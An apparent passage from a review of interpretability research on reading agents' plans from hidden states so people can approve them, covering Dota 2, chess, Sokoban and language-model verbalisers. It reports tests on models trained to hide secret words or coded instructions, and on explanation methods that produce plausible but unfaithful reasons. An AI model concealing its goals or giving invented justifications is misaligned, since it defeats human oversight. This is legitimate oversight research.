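The researchers attached small networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to the agent's memory. Each decoder forecasts one kind of event or reward, such as which part of the map a hero will reach, which enemy buildings the hero will help to destroy (the "team objectives"), or which of the team's own buildings the enemy will destroy (the "enemy objectives"). Others forecast gold, kills and deaths. Training these decoders doesn't change the agent, with one exception mentioned in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement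 Learning* (2019), OpenAI's main paper on the agent. The forecast of the team's chance of winning did feed back into the agent, with a very small weight.

A decoder needs correct answers to learn from. In Sokoban, researchers could wait until the game was over, but OpenAI Five's training processed games in slices of 34 seconds, and a tower might fall long after the slice had ended. Raiman and colleagues dealt with this by computing the labels backwards through each slice:

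yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 otherwise, yₜ is the label the decoder should output, and γ is a decay factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a tower falls at the fourth step, the labels for the first four steps are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the slice ends with the tower still standing, the calculation starts from the decoder's own forecast at that point. A forecast of 0.5 gives a label of 0.45 one step earlier and about 0.41 the step before that. The decoder therefore learns partly from its own later forecasts, so information about a distant event can reach a slice that doesn't contain it.

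The real decay factor was 1 − 1/900 per step of about 0.13 seconds. An event a minute away has a label of about 0.61, and one ninety seconds away, about 0.47.

A single number of this kind combines how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. The decoder should output about 0.47 for an attack that is certain to come in ninety seconds, and almost the same for one that has a 60% chance of coming in thirty seconds. A person deciding whether to approve the attack would probably want to know which it was.

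Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself, using a threshold to turn each number into a yes or a no. As the agent trained, forecasts of team objectives improved until about version 10,000 of 56,000, while forecasts of enemy objectives improved until the end. Decoders attached to the fully trained agent also gave correct forecasts earlier than decoders attached to the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

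The warning time somewhat overstates how early a person could rely on a decoder, because it is measured from the first moment the decoder correctly forecast the event.

It is also unclear how much of the forecasting the decoders did themselves, since they have several layers and can compute more than a linear probe can. The comparison with the untrained agent shows that training added useful information to the hidden state. But Raiman and colleagues didn't compare their decoders with ones given the raw observation, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

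*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same worry about Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from the network's hidden state, but the probes might have computed the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues resolved this by recovering the board with linear probes, which worked once the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

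Researchers can also vary the size of the decoder to test whether it is solving the task itself, in which case larger decoders should do consistently better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating to a goal, and reports no consistent improvement. The best decoder predicted the model's next action 66% of the time, but the best result for the next five actions together was only 7%. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the hidden state does contain some information about the route. The 7% is still far below the 87% that Chung and colleagues achieved for five moves when they could read MuZero's search.

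### Forecasting an event and reading an intention

During the two games against OG, Raiman and colleagues drew the decoders' forecasts on a map. A red line from a hero to a building marked a forecast that the hero would attack it within about a minute. In the first game, lines ran to the enemy's towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then, lines also ran to towers inside the enemy's base, and the team attacked those 29 seconds later.

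In the second game, the decoders first forecast an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds the heroes had approached it, and the forecast now included a tower on the left side of the enemy's base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend, and the decoders no longer forecast a continued attack.

The forecast would have changed in the same way whether the decoder was detecting the agent's intention to attack or only signs that an attack was likely. An experienced commentator, who has no plan for the heroes, would also have stopped expecting the attack when the defender arrived. The change in the forecast is therefore not enough to show that the agent planned to attack and gave up when it noticed the defender.

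The same method, applied to the same hidden state, also forecast which of the agent's own buildings the enemy would destroy. The agent can't have intended those attacks, so the hidden state must contain information that predicts events the agent doesn't choose. The forecasts of the agent's own attacks might rest on the same sort of information, such as whether its heroes are strong, close to a tower and unopposed. In one scene, the decoder also forecast that a hero was about to die, though the hero narrowly escaped. That forecast clearly doesn't mean that the agent had planned the hero's death.

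OpenAI Five may still have had plans. An agent that intended to attack a tower would produce the same forecasts, and the argument about memory gives some reason to expect intentions in the hidden state. Raiman and colleagues didn't test for them by intervening on that state. An experimenter could change the hidden state so that the decoder forecasts an attack on the top tower instead of the middle one, and then see where the heroes go. A decoder with several layers doesn't directly supply a direction to add to the hidden state, as a linear probe does, but the experimenter can calculate one. Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban agent's moves with interventions of this kind, as did Taufeeque and colleagues.

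An experiment with language models shows why the missing test matters. For *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers gave models the first sentence of a story and trained a probe to predict which animal the model would mention in the second. Then, at the last word of the prompt, they replaced the hidden state in every layer with the one from a story that had led to a different animal. If the model had already chosen the animal at that point, it should now have written about the other one. The result seemed to fail the researchers' requirement that a planned feature affect what the model writes. They judged it unlikely that the models were planning the animal, even though the probe could predict it.

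Another difficulty is that the labels researchers choose may not match the agent's own subgoals. Raiman and colleagues labelled events such as the fall of a tower because the game records them, but the agent may divide up its plan differently. Bush and colleagues had this problem in preliminary work on a game other than Sokoban. They found little evidence that the agent represented the directions it would walk in over the rest of the game, and better evidence that it represented those for the next sixteen steps. They suspected that even this label was only correlated with the concepts the agent was really using to plan.

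Researchers can sometimes label subgoals directly. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The experimenters knew which subgoal lay behind each stretch of behaviour, but the training data didn't name it. Linear probes could recover the subgoal about half the time just past the middle of the network, but after longer training they did worse again close to the output. A named subgoal is closer to what an approval request needs, but this accuracy is too low to rely on, and nobody has an equivalent record of subgoals for Dota 2.

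A forecast is enough for some purposes. At the event where OpenAI Five played OG, people also played a cooperative game alongside the agents, which shared parts of what the researchers call their plans. A teammate who learns that a hero will probably be at the top tower in a minute can use this, whatever the forecast is based on. But a forecast isn't enough for approval. A teammate has nothing to refuse in "the enemy will destroy your tower", and refusing "we will attack the top tower" has an effect only if there is a plan or a lock for the refusal to act on, as in the two-key game.

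### Looking ahead in a single pass

Researchers have better evidence from chess, partly because they can choose positions where they know the best line of play. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines explicit search with a neural network. The network's policy head assigns a probability to every legal move, and its value head predicts who will win. With its search running, Leela is an explicit planner like MuZero.

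Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It receives one position and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The network is a transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

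In this research, a "move" is one turn by one player, so the first and third moves are the player's own and the second is the opponent's reply. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook's move to h4 when it chooses the knight's move.

The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version of the network didn't. Choosing puzzles this way makes look-ahead more likely, so we can't infer from the results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

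Their main tool was activation patching. They changed one small detail of a position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked, and ran the network on both positions. They then reran the original position, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the probability of the winning move dropped sharply, the numbers for that square in that layer were important for finding it.

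In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers on the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also tested 61 other squares in each puzzle. Even the square with the largest effect among these gave an average drop of only 0.55, or from 50% to about 37%. In the example, the network's choice of knight move depends on information stored at h4, the square where the rook will move later.

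Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a part of the transformer that moves information between squares, often carries this information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. When the researchers set the number controlling that connection in the head, L12H12, to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

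Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where a rook would land on the third move, and did the same for knights and bishops. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. The network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square. This comes close to meeting Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences.

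Finally, they trained a simple probe to find where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

Unlike the Dota decoders, these experiments together show both that the hidden state contains a later move and that this information affects the present one. Still, the later move isn't a commitment, because it depends on the opponent's reply. An accurate announcement would be "knight to g6 and, if the pawn takes it, rook to h4". The network also receives each new position as a separate input, so it would have to find the rook's move again on its next turn, and that calculation wouldn't include anything a person had approved in the meantime.

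### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate the further ahead the move was. For the seventh move they were weak, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead at around that move.

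The network also looks ahead differently in different types of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just landed and the player then moves somewhere else. If all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, responds more when the line doesn't. A tool trained to read plans in one kind of position might therefore miss them in another.

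*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) shows that raising a chess network's skill setting shifts the important computation to deeper layers, even though the network's weights stay the same. The best layer for reading a plan may therefore also change with the skill setting.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play per position. Cruz tested whether the network also considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. The network gave each line a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so the later moves of both lines seem to influence the choice between them.

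Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network by a different method. They approximated its layers with thousands of features, each responding to something fairly specific, such as the squares that an opponent's rook defends. They then identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network clearly preferred one move. Different candidate moves thus rely largely on different features in the same pass. A tool that finds a complete and sensible line in the hidden state could therefore have found one that the network is about to reject.

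Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. That distinction may matter less for an approval request than it seems. If the network represents a later move, and changing that representation changes what it plays now, a person can learn something about the coming game by reading the representation, however it arose. It matters more whether the network acts on the line of moves it represents.

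### Forgotten puzzles

The Leela network sometimes works out a winning line and then plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading a provisional move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. For each layer, they cancelled the later layers' contributions and passed the result to the policy head.

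The provisional moves improve with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between the layers, the sixth layer's moves earned a rating of 993, the fourteenth layer's earned 1670, and the complete network's earned 2268, so much of the network's strength comes from its last layers. In one puzzle, the provisional choice changed from greedy captures to checks and then to a quiet rook move, all of which would have lost, before the complete network chose the winning knight sacrifice.

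In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output replaced it with a worse one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the Lichess collection, but kept the forgotten puzzles instead of the solved ones. This gave them 8,648 positions, compared with 23,601 solved ones. To make sure the network could handle the rest of the line, they kept a position only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

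Among these forgotten puzzles, 45.6% have a winning line that ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The correct first move gives check in 77% of the puzzles, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the same network's value head gives the player a better chance of winning from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move the policy head selected.

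Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these positions to test whether the look-ahead had failed and a middle layer had found the right move by luck. They found that the network still represented the continuation of the winning line, even though it didn't play the first move. Patching the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and so did cutting the single connection in L12H12. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting it lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

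The reversal usually comes very late. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, when only one calculation remains.

### Why the network abandons the winning move

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. They used scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much the moves favoured at each layer changed factors such as the safety of the player's king and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safer ones.

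To test whether this preference causes the wrong moves, they calculated the direction in the hidden state that would make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and added a push in that direction just before the final layer. With this push, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the push's direction or strength. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random pushes had much less effect.

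This is good evidence that caution contributes to the wrong moves. It is weaker evidence that the push simply uncovers an answer the network already had, because on the general set the push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved without the push. Part of the gain probably comes from making the network more aggressive, which suits puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The patching and the probe are stronger evidence that the network had found the winning line.

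These figures also suggest that forgotten puzzles make up roughly 4% to 5% of the general set. The push solved 519 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles that the network had failed, and the two success rates give that total only if about 450 of the failures were forgotten puzzles. The rate in ordinary games could be quite different, since most positions don't have a single winning move.

Leela's policy head learns to imitate the results of search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle, and it favored the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the network would have learned to play the winning move if these positions had come up in training. Its preference for safe moves is probably a habit that works well in most games and carries over to positions where it doesn't.

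Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in detail in the newer Leela network. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network slightly preferred a pawn capture on g7. One cause turned out to be White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. The network's preferences changed completely when the researchers removed this pawn from the board, or left it there and switched off the feature that detects it:

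| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues think the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence. This is a single position, and they don't show how often the same thing happens. But the result comes from a different Leela network and a different method, and it fits the idea that an overly cautious evaluation can outweigh a win the network has detected.

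Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but investigated the cause in only one, and can't say exactly how that network implements its preference for safety. Something similar may happen in language models that play games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between what a probe can read from a model about the state of the game and the action the model chooses. But in one version of the game, even an optimal player's actions would be only weakly related to its beliefs about the opponent's next move, so a weak relation doesn't prove that a model ignores its beliefs.

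### Checking the line against the move

Suppose an approval tool had examined one of the forgotten puzzles. It might have found the winning sacrifice in a middle layer, read the next move with a probe and reported, "I will sacrifice the queen and then give checkmate." The person approves, and the network makes a quiet rook move instead. The tool would have correctly read a line that was in the hidden state and influenced the network's calculation, but it would have been wrong about what the agent was going to do.

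The most obvious precaution is for the tool to wait until the network has chosen a move, then compare it with the first move of the decoded line. If they differ, the tool shouldn't announce the line. This would catch every forgotten puzzle, because the mistake is in the first move. But the person would have no plan for the move the network chose. The probes may not provide one, because Jenner and colleagues trained them on positions in which the network played the best line, and nobody knows how well they would decode the follow-up to an inferior move.

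Comparing first moves also doesn't show whether the network will keep to the line later. In chess, a designer could test this by playing out the opponent's expected reply, running the network on the resulting position and checking whether it chooses the third move the tool is about to announce. This amounts to a small search outside the network, and it works because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does. In Dota 2, the tool would need to predict what five opponents will do over the next minute.

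With enough search, the complete Leela engine finds the correct move in forgotten puzzles even though the network alone rates another move higher. The engine plays the move its search has visited most, so for an agent of this kind, the line the search settles on is a better source for the announcement than anything read from the network's middle layers.

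## Turning an internal plan into words a person understands

Most people couldn't judge whether to approve a plan shown as a line of chess moves from Leela's search or a board of arrows decoded from a Sokoban agent, so a designer has to put the plan into words first. The four main ways to do this differ in how closely the words depend on the agent's internal plan.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What ties the words to the plan |
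|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Decoded facts or search statistics | Fixed sentences with the blanks filled in | Each blank holds a value read from the agent |
| A person's own vocabulary | Concepts that people supply, and samples from the agent's model of the game | A reason why another plan would be worse | Tests of the reason against that model |
| Learned rationales | The board and the move | A reason that a human player might give | Nothing beyond the move itself |
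| Activation-to-text models | The hidden state and a question | An answer in free text | Training on examples with known answers |

### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks. In Sokoban, a program could follow the decoded arrows from each box to a target and fill in a template to print "I will push the top box to the left target". The choice of box and target comes from the hidden state, and a designer can check it against the squares it was decoded from.

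Any mistake in the decoding also ends up in the sentence. If the tool finds the right target for each box 90% of the time, with independent errors, a sentence about all four boxes will be completely right only about 66% of the time. The designer also needs a rule for gaps, since the decoded routes in Sokoban are often missing an arrow. If the program fills the gap with the shortest path, the sentence will read fluently but be partly a guess, so it would be safer to print that the route is unclear. The template probably shouldn't contain the word "first", because Taufeeque and colleagues had trouble reading the order of the boxes.

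Templates can also describe the results of a search. Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses in a modified form, simulates many possible continuations of a game, returns more often to moves that have gone well, and records the results in a tree. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, built explanations from such trees for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough.

Their program first cuts the tree down to the recommended move, the most likely replies and a few alternatives. It then summarises the thousands of simulated games that follow these moves by counting how many reached certain scenarios, such as the loss of a particular piece. If a piece survives in 70% of the simulated games after one move and in 30% after another, the program can give that difference as a reason. The templates turn the statistics into remarks such as "I'm pretty sure we are winning here".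 When the program compares moves, it chooses between "could very well be equal" and "definitely worse" based on how far apart the moves' estimated values are and how certain the estimates are.

The user can ask why the program recommends a move, why it doesn't recommend another, or, further down the tree, what it would do in a later position. Near the ends of the branches, only a few simulations support each answer, so the user can find out where the program's predictions become unreliable. In the two-key game, this would let a person ask "why not the blue key?" before answering the request.

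The explanation has to come from the same search that chose the move, because another run of the same algorithm might build a different tree and choose a different move, as Baier and Kaisers point out. Someone also has to list beforehand the scenarios that an explanation can include. If nobody lists "the other player can no longer get the red key", it won't appear in the explanation, even if most of the simulated games end that way.

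### The skull and the sword

An agent may process a game as pixels or the contents of a console's memory, while a person thinks about keys and ladders. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, call this vocabulary mismatch. Translating the agent's model into symbols invented by a program doesn't solve the problem if they mean nothing to the user, so Sreedharan and Kambhampati want people to supply at least part of the vocabulary.

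In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the hero, Panama Joe, has to reach a key. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest platform, jump over a skull and continue to the key. A user who doesn't know that the skull is deadly might ask why Joe doesn't walk through it. The agent could show a simulation in which Joe dies, but the user might not realise what killed him. A better answer is that Joe can't move left when he's next to a skull unless he has a sword.

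Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, developed a way to find such answers automatically:

1. People supply concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples of situations in which each is true or false. The researchers train a classifier to recognise each concept, and add its negation to the list.
2. The user proposes another plan. The program runs it in the agent's model of the game and finds the first action that fails.
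3. The program lists every concept that is false at that moment. Any of them might be a condition that the action needs.
4. It samples nearby situations in which the same action works. If a concept on the list is false in one of them, the action doesn't need it, and the program crosses it off.
5. It reports a concept that is still on the list. If the list is empty, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

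Suppose the list for walking left contains "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder". The program finds one situation in which Joe walks left without the key and another in which he walks left off the ladder, which leaves only "no skull on the left". Because the classifiers make mistakes, the full method updates a probability for each concept and drops a concept only when its probability is very low.

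Sometimes the user's plan would work but cost more than the agent's. In a modified version of the game where Joe can attack the skull, the program explains that attacking costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

In tests on four failing plans in Montezuma's Revenge, the program found the right condition every time, though in one case with only 51% confidence. That condition was true in most situations, so finding it true whenever the action worked was weak evidence that the action needed it. For the same reason, an irrelevant concept could stay on the list if it happened to be true in every sampled situation.

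Sreedharan and colleagues showed 20 students an explanation that named the missing condition and a shorter one that only pointed out the failing action, and 19 preferred the first. Another group played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. After a failed move, 23 students read the missing condition, while 25 saw a picture that highlighted what an agent would supposedly focus on. Those who read the condition finished in 44 seconds on average, and those who saw the picture took 134 seconds.

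This is better evidence than a rating, because the students had learned something they could use. But the picture was a weak point of comparison, because it highlighted the switch without showing what to do with it.

The method checks whether a reason is true in the agent's model of the game, not whether the agent used that reason. It would give the same explanation for an agent that jumps over skulls out of habit as for one that foresaw the collision. Sreedharan and Kambhampati accept this. They use Langley's 2019 distinction between explaining why one plan is better than another and explaining how the agent arrived at its decision, and they consider their approach well suited to the first.

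This may be enough for some approval requests. If taking the red key would lock another player out, the person should know that, whether or not the agent took it into account. However, the reason may hold only in the current situation. On the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, Joe can't get a sword, so the program would give the condition as "not next to a skull". A user who remembered this as a general rule would wrongly refuse a later plan in which Joe has a sword and walks through.

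The actions need names too. DoorKey's agent turns and steps forward, but a person would call the whole sequence "fetching the key". Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that people could label stretches of play and a classifier could learn to recognise them. The method also needs a game whose rules and costs people can express in such terms. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) warns that this may not be possible in more complex environments.

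### Reasons borrowed from Frogger players

Another approach is to collect explanations from people who play the game and train a network to produce similar ones. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced this as a way to explain an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) tried it with real explanations from players of Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump between logs to cross a river.

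The researchers asked 60 people to play and think aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player gave a reason, which a speech recogniser wrote down and the player could correct. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. The researchers then trained a network on these pairs to turn moves into reasons, much as a translation program learns from pairs of sentences. The network's input was the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left.

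Ehsan and colleagues trained two versions, a focused one that received only the squares around the frog and a complete one that received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the focused version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete version's explanation was that the frog wanted to be more central, to have more time to react to cars from either side. Both explanations are sensible, but nothing in the input could show whether either gave the real reason for the move.

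The researchers showed 128 participants five short videos of moves. Each video came with three rationales: one from the network, one that the researchers had picked as the best human explanation, and one drawn at random from the collection. Participants rated how much each rationale increased their confidence in the frog, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move and how much it helped them understand the move. The network's rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four, and the best human ones scored higher still. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random explanations are a weak baseline.

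Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. The complete version gave more confidence in the agent to 48 of them, and the focused version to 15. Many thought the complete version showed long-term planning. One said that knowing the agent's plans would let them catch its mistakes before it made them.

An approval request is supposed to reveal the agent's plan, but the rationales in this experiment could not, because human players made the moves in the videos and there was no agent with a plan to reveal. Participants attributed foresight to the frog because the sentences resembled those of people who think ahead. Some judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reason themselves, and a network trained on other players' reasons is likely to do well on that test.

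Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales don't necessarily reveal how an agent makes decisions, and that they give up accuracy on this point for speed. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, similarly described the rationales to *Communications of the ACM* as justifications that people can understand. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) notes that the Frogger study mainly measured whether people felt they understood, and tests instead whether rationales improve people's own performance. An improvement would show that a rationale contains good advice about the game, though the agent might still have moved for another reason.

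In the two-key game, a network of this kind could produce a convincing reason for taking the red key, and an equally convincing one for taking the blue key if the agent had turned towards that instead.

### Asking a second model

A language model can also learn to answer questions about another network's hidden state, a task Pan and colleagues call LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how they create the training examples. One language model writes a prompt that gives the target model an attribute, such as a persona or a goal. It also writes a question about that attribute and the correct answer. The researchers run the target model on the prompt and save its hidden state. They then train another model, the verbaliser, to give the correct answer from the hidden state and the question.

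Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million examples of more varied kinds. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the verbaliser had to predict the words that came just before or after the ones that had produced the hidden state. To pass a saved vector v to the verbaliser, the researchers put a placeholder in the question and change the verbaliser's own hidden state h at that position:

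h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction turns v into a vector of length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. This works like an intervention that adds a "blue key" direction to an agent's hidden state, except that here the change affects what a second model writes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the verbalisers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models played the word game Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier tool for reading hidden states did so 4% of the time. For another model, which followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%.

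Taboo is the only game in these tests, and the verbaliser's answers were wrong about four times out of five. A verbaliser that was wrong this often about the agent's next subgoal would be of little use to a person deciding whether to approve that subgoal.

Even when a verbaliser answers correctly, its answer may not come from the target model's own reasoning. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. Verbalisers trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly on average when they read the hidden state of the language model Llama. Llama also got 64% when given only the original text and the question. With another model, Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% from the hidden state.

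Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the target model's input text from its hidden state. Answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the verbaliser's for most types of question. The verbaliser might therefore be recovering that text and then answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the verbaliser knowledge that the target model lacked, it made up answers from that knowledge.

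In a game, it is easy to mistake a guess based on the board for a reading of the agent's plan. A verbaliser that knew the rules of DoorKey and could recover the board from the agent's hidden state could write "I will fetch the key and open the door" without finding any plan. As with a probe, the designer needs a baseline, which here is the same language model answering from the board alone. Recovering the secret words in Taboo is stronger evidence than answering the currency questions, because the prompts didn't contain those words.

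Researchers have also had mixed success reproducing the LatentQA results. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce them from the released code and trained model. Li and colleagues trained their own verbalisers, which worked, so the problem may be in the released code or model.

This method would be harder to use on the agents in the previous sections. In these experiments, the verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the model it reads, but a copy of a Sokoban agent can't write. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden state, accuracy on the currency questions was 0%, compared with 78% when Llama read its own hidden state from the same layer. On questions about which sport an athlete plays, it was 20%, compared with 83%. A Sokoban agent's hidden state has even less in common with a language model's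 than Llama's has with Ministral's.

A designer could train a new verbaliser on the game agent's hidden states, but would need questions with known answers. The designer could get the answer to "which key will you take first?" from recorded games, but nobody knows the answer to "why that key?" If the designer used people's guesses instead, the verbaliser's explanations would be much like Frogger rationales, even though the hidden state was part of the input.

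### When there is no word for the plan

Every method so far works best when the person already has a word for what the agent is doing, as people often do in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the same program for concepts that people don't have.

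AlphaZero combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, so for each position there is a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the hidden state. They search for a v with as few non-zero numbers as possible that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the hidden state at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the hidden state at the same step of a rejected line. The concept is then at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

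This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar to people. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns in human grandmasters' games explained them too well.

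Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, while another went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

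The study had a tiny sample and no control group to solve the second set of puzzles without studying the solutions, so the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues concede that the grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Still, the results suggest that people can learn from an agent's plans even when nobody has a name for the idea behind them.

The method doesn't name the concepts it finds either. The researchers tried to describe one as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, but admitted that this might not capture it fully. In one puzzle illustrating the concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the black king's position so much that White could later give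 up the queen and still come out ahead.

For this plan, a template would print something like "bishop to g5, then back to e3". This is accurate, but most people would think the agent was wasting a move and might refuse. To judge the request properly, they would need to know about the queen sacrifice that comes several moves later and understand why the pawn matters. The grandmasters learned such ideas by studying examples for a long time, which a person can't do every time an agent asks for permission.

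### Can an expert's judgement be put into words?

Part of a strong agent's play may always be hard to explain. The Go program AlphaGo combined a tree search with a network that estimated how promising each position was. The search is easy to put into words because it consists of moves and replies. The network's estimate is based on what it learned from a huge number of games rather than on a short list of reasons. Human experts may have a similar difficulty when a move feels wrong before they can explain why.

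A program could always search for a few lines of play that agree with the network's estimate and present them as its reasons. These lines might convince a person while explaining very little about why the network rates the position so highly. Finding a mistake in one of them would not change the estimate, because the estimate never depended on that line. Pressure to justify every move could therefore produce more invented reasons. It could also make the agent weaker if the person approves only moves that come with a good argument.

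When asking for approval, the agent could instead admit that it can't give a reason and report its record: "I can't explain why I rate this plan highly, but I have won 80% of the games in which I gave a plan this rating." The person could then decide how much to trust the rating. But the record covers only the results somebody counted, so it wouldn't show how often these plans had left another player without a key.

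DanielFilan (2021), in *Challenge*, was more hopeful about explanation and challenged researchers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unusual strategy, such as copying its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's numbers.

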